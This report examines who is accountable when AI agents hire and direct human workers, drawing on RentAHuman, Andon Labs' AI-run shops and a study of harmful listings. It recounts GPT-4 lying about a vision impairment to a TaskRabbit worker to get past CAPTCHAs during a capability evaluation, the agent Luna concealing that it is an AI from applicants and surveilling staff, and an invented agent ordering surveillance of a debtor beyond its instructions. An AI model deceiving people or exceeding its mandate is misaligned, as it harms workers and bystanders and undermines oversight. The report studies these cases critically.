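# Who Is Accountable When AI Agents Hire and Direct Human Workers

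## What happens when an AI agent hires a person?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, payment cards and job sites. Some of these agents now hire people. To get a parcel collected or a shopfront photographed, an agent can post the job on a website, choose among the applicants, instruct the one it picks and release the pay. The worker may never deal with a human on the other side. If the money does not arrive, the worker gets hurt, or the job turns out to be part of something harmful, it is hard to say who is accountable. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, points out that no legal system treats an AI agent as a person, so the agent itself cannot be held accountable.

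Agents can hire people through ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork if someone gives them card details or a login, as Krook explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). A few marketplaces exist specifically for agents to hire people. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is by far the busiest, and most of what is publicly known about how this hiring works comes from it.

### One hire, step by step

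A hire begins when the deployer, the person or company the agent acts for, gives the agent a goal in ordinary language and connects it to a marketplace. A common way to connect it is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* defines as an open standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. In practice, the protocol gives the agent a list of actions it can take on somebody else's service. RentAHuman also accepts requests through a REST API, an older and more general way for one program to send commands to another over the web.

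The marketplace's manual, which appears in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, lists commands for searching for people by skill and hourly rate, posting jobs, sending messages, accepting or rejecting applicants, and opening disputes. An agent can open its own account with little more than a name and an email address, or a human operator can use a pairing code to link the agent to an account.

Next, the agent divides the goal into tasks. It does what it can on a computer and looks for people to do the rest. Any competent assistant divides work this way, but the JURIST commentator observes that a machine can produce hundreds of small tasks for hundreds of workers in the time a person takes to write one email. Nobody has to tell the workers that their tasks serve the same goal.

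Each job becomes a listing (a "bounty" on RentAHuman) with a description, a price and the number of people wanted, from 1 to 500. The agent can also skip the listing and write to one person directly. A job posted through a software interface, rather than by hand on a web page, is a programmatic post. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from RentAHuman in February 2026 and warned that a human can use the same interface directly or supervise an agent that uses it. A programmatic post therefore shows how a job arrived, but not whether a machine decided to post it.

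When someone applies, the marketplace can notify the agent automatically, and the agent reads the applications and accepts one. On its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, RentAHuman invites customers to choose a person themselves or leave the match to their agent. The worker then does the job and sends back evidence. According to Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026), this is usually a photograph with a time stamp or location data, which the agent checks against the task.

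That evidence can expose the worker. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from a single day in May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5% required action in the physical world, 37.1% asked for a photograph and 30.9% asked for proof of the worker's identity. The study did not measure what workers sent or whether they were paid.

The pay is usually held in escrow during the work. DC Courts define escrow as an arrangement in which a neutral third party holds money until all the conditions of an agreement are met. On RentAHuman, the marketplace itself holds the money, though it also takes a cut of each payout. Once the agent or the deployer approves the evidence, the money goes to the worker. In the manual's example of a job for one chosen worker, the pay goes out automatically two days after the deadline if the hiring side does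 nothing. If the hiring side opens a dispute, the money is frozen until an administrator has reviewed the case. Business customers with "enterprise" accounts pay only after they confirm completion, so no money is held for their workers in the meantime. The sums are small, with Mehta and Deshkumar finding a median price of $25 per worker.

Accounts differ on how much a human is involved. Becher describes software that pays from its own digital wallet, with people stepping in only when the agent gets stuck. The manual sends standard customers to a card checkout page, so a person probably clicks to fund each hire unless the agent holds the card details. OpenTrain, another marketplace open to agents, requires a human to confirm an agent's request to hire before any money moves, according to its *Developer Documentation*. "An AI hired me" can thus describe a fully automatic purchase or a recommendation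 approved by a manager who at least had a chance to see what the job was.

### The five parties

Besides the deployer and the AI agent, a hire involves a developer, a marketplace and a worker. The developer is the company that built the AI model or the agent software; these may be two different companies. The marketplace is the website that matches people offering work with whoever posts jobs, and it often handles the payment. The worker is the human who does the job, whatever status labour law gives that person. The division of information and control varies from one hire to another, but it commonly looks like this:

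| Party | Information it usually has | What it usually controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own goal, and whatever the agent reports back | The goal, the budget, the agent's access to cards and accounts, and whether a human must approve each hire |
| Developer | How the system tends to behave in general; seldom anything about a particular job | Built-in limits and standing instructions |
| AI agent | The goal, every job that serves it, and the workers' replies | The wording of jobs, the choice of worker and the check on the evidence, within the access the deployer gave |
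| Marketplace | Listings, accounts and payments, but not the purpose behind a job | Who may register, which listings stay up, the money in escrow, and disputes |
| Worker | The job description, the price, and what is visible on the spot | Whether to accept, how to carry out the job, and when to walk away |

Krook describes the arrangement as a pyramid, with the deployer at the top, the AI agent in the middle and the workers at the bottom. The developer is outside the pyramid, but its safeguards and standing instructions limit what the agent will do. The agent therefore works under instructions from at least two sources. It can depart from both because it makes a mistake, because its training produced behaviour that people didn't want, or because an outsider planted instructions in material it reads.

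Workers know the least about who is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that RentAHuman's own data labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that had come through software interfaces, so workers could not reliably tell whether a person or a program was hiring them. Better labels would only partly solve this. YeckehZaare, who worked with a later set of labels, notes that users or the platforms supply them, and that they cannot show who designed a task, supervised it or benefited from it.

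The word "agent" has an older meaning in law, which causes some confusion. A legal agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, as an estate agent acts for a landlord. An AI agent does something similar in practice, but it is not a person, and people disagree about whether the rules for legal agents apply to it.

### Liability, moral responsibility and accountability

People who ask who is responsible for a job that went wrong may mean different things. Some only want to know who caused the problem. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats causing a harm as necessary but not sufficient for both legal liability and moral responsibility. A worker who photographs a front door helps cause whatever somebody later does with the photograph, but may have done nothing wrong.

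Legal liability means that the law can make someone pay, keep a promise or face punishment. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) defines it as legal responsibility, including sanctions for misbehaviour. But someone can be liable without having misbehaved. For example, an employer who was not careless can still owe compensation for an employee's careless driving.

Moral responsibility concerns blame, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates being a fitting target of blame or resentment from answerability, the obligation to give one's reasons. On that account, a person who directs an AI agent first owes an explanation, and faces blame only if the explanation neither justifies nor excuses what happened. Blame does not always match legal liability. A deployer might lose a lawsuit over an accident that no reasonable person would blame it for, or deserve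 contempt for a scheme that broke no law.

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and put it right. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) adds remedies, including steps to guarantee that the harm does not happen again.

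Usage is not settled, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* counts liability as part of accountability. Separating the two is useful in practice because an insurer may settle an injured worker's claim without anyone ever finding out why the agent sent the worker to that address. The agent's records could help explain that decision, but the agent has no property or liberty to lose, so it is a poor candidate for the actor in Bovens's definition.

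### How this differs from ride-hailing

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber have for years used algorithmic management, which means using software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. In ride-hailing, the company that wrote the software also runs the work. It sets the fares, decides which drivers may use the app and collects the passenger's money. When the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, it could look at the control that a single company had over them.

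An agent marketplace divides those functions. The developer wrote the software that issues the instructions, the deployer supplied the purpose and the money, and the marketplace owns the site where the parties meet. Each can point to something important that another party controls. The deployer may also be hard to find. *AI's latest side hustle*, an article in the human-resources publication HRD, raises the possibility that the client is an AI agent created by an anonymous developer, running on computers in another country and paying in cryptocurrency.

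Older task marketplaces are closer to this arrangement than ride-hailing is. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* describes workers as independent contractors, not employees of the marketplace or of the "requester" who posts the task. Software cannot be the requester, though, because it cannot be a party to such a contract. The contrast with Uber also shrinks when one company has several roles, such as a deployer that builds its own agent and recruits through its own site.

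### An invented case: the address checks

The following invented case adapts a scenario from the JURIST commentary in which someone tells an AI agent to find out a person's daily routine, and the agent splits the work among strangers who each see only one harmless errand. In this version, nobody asks for any spying.

A debt-collection firm has a list of 400 debtors and wants to know whether they still live at the addresses on it. The firm connects an outside developer's AI agent to a marketplace where it can hire people, sets a budget and tells it to check the addresses. For each address, the agent posts a listing offering a stranger $25 to go to the house, look for the debtor's name by the door, photograph it and report back. The listings mention neither the debts nor the firm, and no one at the firm reads them.

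Most of the errands go smoothly. One worker visits the right house and uploads a clear photograph, but the agent wrongly rejects it, and the worker never receives the $25. Another falls through a rotten porch step on the way to a front door and breaks an ankle.

At a third address the evidence is ambiguous, and the agent goes beyond its instructions. It posts a new set of jobs at the same price. One worker notes when a woman leaves the building in the morning, another photographs a place she visits in the afternoon, and someone else records which car is parked outside at night. None of them knows about the others, or that the woman owes money. After a week she has noticed strangers watching her. She is frightened and complains to the police.

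Does the firm, which never saw the listing, owe the first worker $25, or does the marketplace, which handled the payment? Would the answer change if the law counted the worker as an employee? Who pays for the broken ankle, when a debtor owned the step and software gave the instruction to climb it? Did anyone commit a crime against the woman, given that the firm never asked for the surveillance and each worker saw only a small errand? If nobody did, who has to explain to her what happened and make sure it stops?

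## Which AI agents have hired or managed people so far?

The address-check example is invented, but AI agents have hired real people since at least 2023. Only a few cases are well documented, and in each one humans did more than the headlines suggested. The fullest accounts usually come from the organisations that ran the experiments, so reports from workers and visitors are useful for checking them.

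### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker (2023)

Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that tested whether the model could acquire money and computers and make copies of itself. During the test, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. This was an early and famous case of an AI system hiring a person.

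OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report on the model, briefly describes how GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 concluded in its written reasoning that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then sent the answer to the CAPTCHA.

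*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' own account of the test, shows that the evaluators, rather than GPT-4, had the idea of hiring someone to get past CAPTCHAs. Their instructions told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a paid service that solves them, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a fake name, Mary Brown. They had not yet built a tool for GPT-4 to use a web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked whatever it asked for and sent back the contents of each page as text.

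The model still wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from the list, and supplied the email address and password for the new account. The worker had the account ready about 15 minutes after they first exchanged messages.

GPT-4 then tried to log in and got another CAPTCHA. It planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a new line of reasoning, which said that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 followed this reasoning and sent the worker a screenshot.

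After the worker solved the first CAPTCHA, the site produced a second, and the worker then asked whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 came up with the excuse about poor eyesight without anyone suggesting it. But the researchers had provided the false name Mary, and the worker had already greeted the model by that name, so the worker was wrong about who was hiring before GPT-4 invented anything.

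The worker solved the second puzzle and got a five-star review and a 10% tip. By then the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test to avoid bothering the worker again. The system card omits the instruction to hire someone, the hint and the failed login, but it reports that the early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources.

The evaluators were accountable for this hire. They chose the task, supplied the money and the name, and had a person at the keyboard who could have refused to send any of the messages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 498* lists OpenAI as the alleged developer, and OpenAI and the GPT-4 researchers as the alleged deployers. The worker could not have known this at the time. To complain, they would have had only a fake name and TaskRabbit's customer service.

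### RentAHuman (2026)

RentAHuman opened this kind of hiring to anyone with an agent. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani developed the site and launched it in early February 2026. Becher reports that its home page included the words "AI needs your body". The work on offer included deliveries, photography and attending events.

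Futurism's *Boss Moves* found more than 470,000 people listed on RentAHuman soon after its launch, but doubted that the service was working as advertised. On *RentAHuman*, the company's page on the website of startup investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. By July the platform reported more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST, so most of the growth came in the first two weeks.

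All of these figures come from the company. Its counts of people are registrations, which include users like the JURIST commentator, who signed up mostly out of curiosity. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, so the $20,000 is a poor measure of what workers earned. Jobs seem to have been much scarcer than workers. YeckehZaare's sample from one day in May contained 778 RentAHuman listings, about one for every thousand people who had registered by July. The comparison is rough, because the sample may have missed some listings and one listing can be for hundreds of people. Still, it suggests that most people who registered had little chance of being hired.

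The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to get work there in the site's first two weeks. He set his rate at $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him, so he started applying for jobs. One offered $10 for listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, but he never heard back. Then an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. He tried a third job, but after two days of trying, he had earned nothing.

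A pushy human client has to spend time on each reminder, but an agent can easily send ten. Otherwise, the flower delivery looks like an ordinary publicity errand that stood to benefit a startup. The agent made the offer and followed up for a reply. It is unclear whether anyone at the startup thought of the delivery, approved the price or knew about the messages.

That uncertainty can make it harder for workers to tell who is accountable. JURIST notes that agents on RentAHuman usually work for a company or a developer, so somebody could normally answer for a job. Rogers could at least tell that a startup was involved. A worker whose listing names no business would have to start with RentAHuman, which runs the disputes procedure but did not ask for the work.

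### Andon Market in San Francisco (2026)

RentAHuman's jobs are mostly brief, but at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna has managed the same people for months. Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop, studies how agents perform in real businesses. It previously worked with Anthropic on an agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom and at first lost money.

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave the AI agent Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. The shop opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games.

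In Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company explains that Luna advertised for human staff because it had identified a need for them. Luna posted the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports three employees, including a part-timer, before the dismissal in August.

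Some applicants did not know at first that they were talking to software. The Next Web reports that Luna sometimes disclosed this only when asked directly. Luna's stated reason for leaving it out of the job listing was that disclosure would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants". But applicants who would be deterred presumably care whether their boss is an AI, which is a good reason to tell them. One of the people Luna hired was wary of AI scams, according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*.

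Luna was poor at routine management. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. In June, two visitors from the digital psychiatry division of Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not take their money because nobody had authorised the staff to accept payments. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs they bought arrived broken.

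Luna can look at still images from a security camera in the shop. According to Claw Times, a minor website relaying an NBC News report, Luna detected an employee using a phone during a slow hour and then wrote stricter phone rules into the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson, a cofounder of Andon Labs, said this felt dystopian. Andon Labs had given Luna both access to the camera and the authority to write the rules, and could have prevented this by withholding either.

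OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, lists this surveillance along with false statements about the shop and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. Software wrote the summary, so it is weak independent evidence. The Next Web reports that Luna was trying to hire a painter for the shopfront and apparently chose Afghanistan by mistake from a menu on the review site Yelp.

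### The dismissal in August

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee. Luna had left the problem unresolved for months, until people at the company stepped in, but headlines such as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) made the agent sound merciless.

The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, Luna had written the staff handbook six days before hiring the employee. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness would lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook and formally recorded only six of the late arrivals. The employee once opened the shop 68 minutes late, but it is unclear whether that was one of the six. The Next Web adds that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no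 contractual action.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems. Luna once let the employee buy snacks with the company card, then withdrew permission, and the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee was about to leave the shop empty to go to the store, and Luna sent a message telling them to stop.

Eventually someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first proposed a formal warning, the next step in the handbook. It recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it.

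Barmann thought that the humans had led Luna to the decision, and the company said that Luna "needed a nudge". The nudge was strong, because reminding a manager of a rule and then asking whether an employee who keeps breaking it is a good fit suggests the answer. A human manager might well have made the same decision, and Petersson said that one would probably have made it much sooner. But without the company's intervention, Luna might have continued to tolerate the lateness.

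Leniency of this kind can also be unfair to the employee. Someone who gets warnings that lead to nothing, and whose manager records about a third of their late arrivals, may reasonably conclude that lateness is not serious, and then lose the job under a rule their manager had stopped applying. The human review was a safeguard here, and it also matters in law, because some rules on automated dismissal depend on whether a person was genuinely involved.

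Luna rushed to find a replacement. According to Barmann, it recommended a candidate who may have been underqualified and had missed the first interview. Petersson worries more about future agents than about Luna. He told the business magazine Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them.

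Andon Labs was accountable throughout. It formally employs everyone who works at the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so employees can take complaints to it as they would to any other employer. The company has said that nobody's livelihood there depends on an AI's judgement alone, and Petersson said it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Guaranteed pay doesn't help the applicants Luna rejected, however, and some of them may never have learned that software had interviewed them.

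The staff disagree about what Luna is like to work for. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about the shop's failure to make money. Ynet reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an interview in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in which an employee called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

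The same employee sometimes ignores Luna's instructions. If it tells him to check something in the back room, he may stay put to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove a loose coaster that is really an electrical cover built into the floor. He can use his own judgement partly because his pay is guaranteed. A worker on RentAHuman who ignored a mistaken instruction would risk the agent rejecting the job.

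A radio producer visited the shop for KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) and talked to the staff about what happened after the dismissal. The dismissal had alarmed some advocates, who worried about a coming age of "robo-bosses".

### A café in Stockholm (2026)

Andon Labs has also opened a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona. Fortune describes a lead agent that directs other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

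Here too, the staff have had to correct the manager. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

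The oven suggestion could have hurt someone who followed it. Andon Labs set up the café and put Mona in charge, so the company would be the obvious party to hold responsible for an injury. Fortune reports that Andon Labs has built in protections for the people its agents employ, but the only specific guarantees the magazine describes are for workers at the San Francisco shop.

### How autonomous was the hiring?

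An agent can choose a worker without having decided that anyone should be hired, and it can do both without being able to employ or pay them by itself. The cases differ on each of these points:

| Case | Who decided to hire someone? | What did the agent do? | What did humans do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on TaskRabbit | The evaluators | Wrote the job, set the price, chose the worker and gave instructions | Supplied the account and money, operated the browser and gave a hint |
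| Adi on RentAHuman | Unclear | Made an offer and pursued the reporter | Unclear, though a startup stood to benefit |
| Luna at Andon Market | Luna, by the company's account | Advertised, interviewed and selected staff | Provided the money, formally employed the staff, and reviewed and carried out the dismissal |
| Mona in Stockholm | Unclear | Advertised, screened, interviewed and made offers | Set up the business and provided protections for workers |

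Luna's hiring was the most independent of the four cases with good evidence. It is less certain how independently Luna runs the shop from day to day. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name replying to sceptics, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes difficult ones to "the Board". Someone had asked for logs separating Luna's decisions from those made by humans. The post instead gives a description and some examples, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, which are much weaker evidence than logs.

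Other accounts describe Luna as less independent. A reporter for the local news site SFGate visited and wrote in September that humans still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. Moneywise reports that people approve significant purchases. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. All these accounts could be true if Luna handles routine orders alone while people control major spending and dismissals.

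In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of the platform it uses for its own experiments. Pion lets people hand a business over to agents with access to email, phones, banking and a web browser. It is a research preview with a waiting list. Andon Labs chose to employ Luna's staff itself and guarantee their pay, but a company that hires through its own agent might do neither.

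## How many jobs on an AI-agent marketplace are harmful?

The best available count of harmful jobs on an AI-agent marketplace comes from Mehta and Deshkumar's study of RentAHuman. They classified 51 of 303 listings as harmful, or about one in six. A stricter reading of the same listings gives about one in twelve. Both figures include jobs posted by people, so neither is the rate for jobs posted by AI agents.

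### The February 2026 count

On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after RentAHuman opened, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings that its public interface returned, including completed and cancelled jobs. Two coders separately marked each listing as "security-relevant" or not. They discussed any listing they disagreed on, and left it out of the harmful group if they still could not agree.

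The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It is needed because two people who mark most listings as harmless will agree on most of them even if they choose at random. The coders disagreed on 24 listings and agreed on the other 92%. If each had marked a random sixth of the listings as harmful, they would still have agreed on about 72%. Their actual agreement was 20 percentage points higher, out of a possible 28, which gives a kappa of about 0.7.

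Mehta and Deshkumar report a kappa of 0.86, but 24 disagreements would give at most 0.84, even with the most favourable split of the labels, so one of the two figures must be wrong. A kappa of 0.7 would still be respectable, but 24 disputed listings is a lot compared with the 51 in the harmful group.

The coders then sorted the harmful listings into six classes:

| Class | Listings | What the jobs involved | Median price |
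|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Opening accounts for somebody else to use | $13 |
| Impersonation | 4 | Posing as another person in job interviews or at work | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Checking a place, person or fact and reporting back | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following accounts or commenting for pay | $1 |
| Login codes | 1 | Helping with the one-time codes that protect accounts | $60 |
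| Referral fraud | 5 | Joining financial services through somebody's referral link | $4 |

Mehta and Deshkumar report a median of $25 per worker across nearly all the site's listings, including harmless ones but excluding two joke listings priced at about a million dollars. Most of the harmful classes paid less than that median, but one listing could offer the same job to hundreds of people. The social media jobs offered up to 500 places at $1 each.

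The coders counted 51 listings as harmful, but the classes add up to only 35, and two listings appear in two classes each. At least 16 listings therefore count as harmful without a stated reason. If only the classified listings count, the harmful share falls from 17% to about 12%.

Some of the classified jobs also look harmless. Seven of the 12 in the reconnaissance class asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another asked for a geotagged photograph of a glacier, and another asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man at a door in Barcelona. Mehta and Deshkumar included such jobs because someone could use the same method to watch a person or prepare an attack. That is a reason to worry about the method, but it doesn't make a call to a library harmful. Without these nine, 26 listings remain, or about 9%.

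Another job in the class asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face, which is much closer to the surveillance in the address-check case. Even so, one cannot tell from the listing whether the poster was a stalker or an old friend. The coders had only the text of each job, so they could have counted harmless errands as harmful and missed harmful schemes made up of ordinary errands. The second mistake is harder to estimate, because a well-disguised scheme would leave nothing in the listing for a coder to notice.

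### Did AI agents post them?

The site's records show that 204 of the 303 listings came through the ordinary web page, 52 through the REST API and 47 through the Model Context Protocol. The last two groups are the 99 programmatic posts, 32.7% of the total. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound on automation, because a program can also operate a web browser, and its posts would then look like a person's.

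Several signs suggest that software posted many of the 99 jobs. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. The median gap was four minutes across all programmatic posts, compared with 34 minutes for posts made on the web page. Many titles were nearly identical. One series of jobs told workers to send their results to an address that always refers to the computer it is used on. Workers who did so would have sent the results to themselves, so a person probably hadn't checked the listing carefully.

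A person with a short script can publish 20 similar listings in ten minutes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reserves "autonomy" for sustained control in which a system selects and revises its own actions towards a goal. Fast posting and repeated titles are evidence of automation, which requires much less. One listing offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained "I need a body", but a human could easily have written that as a joke or as publicity.

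Mehta and Deshkumar say they directly observed malicious humans using the site, some of them through software. They found only suggestive evidence of agents going beyond what their deployers wanted, and no case of an outsider hijacking an agent to post jobs. The best-supported worry in the study is therefore about people misusing a convenient new tool, and those people might at least be sued or prosecuted.

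Too few jobs were classified to show whether jobs sent by software are more or less harmful than others. Going by the paper's descriptions, at least 17 of the 35 classified jobs were programmatic. That is about half, though programmatic channels carried only a third of all listings. But nine of those 17 were the jobs involving the library calls, the glacier photograph and the soft drink. Without them, at least 8 of the remaining 26 were programmatic, which is close to the programmatic share of all listings.

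### Comparison with Freelancer.com

People were hiring strangers online for dubious work long before AI agents could. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a general freelance marketplace. That research is *Dirty Jobs* (2011), by Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, who collected more than 842,000 jobs posted between 2004 and 2011 and read a random sample of 2,000. They judged 65.4% of the sample legitimate and 29.2% "dirty", and could not classify the rest.

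The reported rate of abuse was lower on RentAHuman than on a site run entirely for human customers, but Motoyama and colleagues used a much broader definition. More than half of the jobs they classed as dirty were for search engine optimisation, or getting a website to appear higher in search results. These included writing articles, which alone made up 9.8% of the sample, and even building links by methods the researchers considered acceptable. Without search engine work, at most 14% of the sample was dirty, which is within the range for RentAHuman.

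Narrower categories are easier to compare. Jobs to create accounts made up about 1.8% of the Freelancer.com sample and 2.6% of the RentAHuman listings. Jobs to supply friends or followers made up about 1.7% on both sites. RentAHuman had only eight listings of the first kind and five of the second, so the similarity may be due to chance. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that opening a marketplace to AI agents raised the share of harmful jobs.

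Nor did it make them cheaper, at least in these data. In 2011 a buyer ordering a thousand at a time could get phone-verified email accounts for 30 cents each and Facebook friends for 2.6 cents each. RentAHuman's posters offered $12 to $15 for an account and $1 for a follow, roughly 40 times as much. The comparison is crude because fifteen years of inflation and better defences against fake accounts would raise the price, and the sellers of 2011 specialised in bulk orders. An agent might also save its deployer hours of recruiting and checking, but that saving would not appear in the price of a job, and neither study measured it.

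Mehta and Deshkumar overstate how new easy recruitment is. They argue that it is the important change, because someone who wanted accomplices used to need criminal contacts or hidden websites, whereas an agent can now find workers on the public web with a few commands. But Freelancer.com was also public, asked users only for a valid email address and charged buyers a refundable $5 to post. RentAHuman added a way for software to run the whole purchase, and an emphasis on work in the physical world. That emphasis mattered less in February than the publicity implied, because 91.7% of the listings could be done remotely.

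Few of the jobs on RentAHuman led to a hire, although software can post jobs faster. Of the 12,049 places on offer for individual workers, 295 were filled, or about 2.4%. Mehta and Deshkumar misread their own data when they write that 295 of 303 listings, or 97.4%, were wholly or partly filled. Another table in the paper gives a rate of 0.8%. The number of applications is uncertain, at 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in the table, but either figure far exceeds the number of hires.

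Roughly 50 of the 303 listings, or about one in six, appear to have led to at least one hire. On Freelancer.com, 46% of jobs had a selected worker, and Motoyama and colleagues thought the real figure was higher because some buyers made private deals. RentAHuman was two weeks old and many of its listings were still open, so its rate may have risen later. In February, someone could advertise a harmful job there very quickly but probably would not get it done.

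### What workers could see

Each listing showed workers the task, the price and the poster's chosen name. The poster-type field in the site's data didn't help distinguish agents from people, because it read "human" for all but three of the 303 listings, including programmatic posts.

Account names were also an unreliable guide to who was posting. One account posted as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", so a worker who had a bad experience with one name could apply to another without realising it was the same account. Anyone can call an account Claude, so the name doesn't show that Anthropic's model was involved. The site's "certified" badge appeared on several of the listings that the coders judged harmful.

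The raw data contained a more reliable clue. The first few letters of each poster's identifier depended on how the account had connected to the site, and Mehta and Deshkumar used these letters to count programmatic posts. A worker could have used them too, but only by downloading the record and knowing what the letters meant.

By the end of May the labels had changed. In the sample that YeckehZaare collected, 71 eligible RentAHuman listings were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, 676 as posted by a human, and 31 as "other". Workers could now sometimes learn that software was involved. But the agent-labelled listings came from only 19 names, and some names appeared with both kinds of label. Three quarters of the agent-labelled jobs required physical action, compared with 44.7% of the human-labelled ones. If that difference is real, the jobs with the most risk of injury are more likely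 to involve software. But with so few posters, one or two busy accounts could have produced the difference.

Workers also had little way to know whether a poster would hire anyone. Of the 37 jobs marked "completed" in February, 35 showed no worker hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters got the work from applicants and then closed the job without accepting or paying them. One of the two applied for a job to see what happened to applicants. The job involved following an Instagram page, which they did, sending a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid.

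That one unpaid application does not support the conclusion that posters exploited the weakness systematically. Some posters may have lost interest and closed the job, or hired someone by another route, and the site may have failed to update its count. The suspicion is reasonable for jobs like following a page, because the poster gets everything it wants as soon as the applicant provides proof. It is less reasonable for deliveries, which applicants would be unlikely to make before being accepted.

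### Could simple screening catch them?

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that a marketplace could run automatically on new listings. Five flag wording about creating accounts, sharing passwords, getting around login codes, impersonating someone, or following accounts in bulk. The other two flag attempts to move contact or payment off the site and jobs that offer many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, or 17.2%, and the coders had judged all but one of these harmful.

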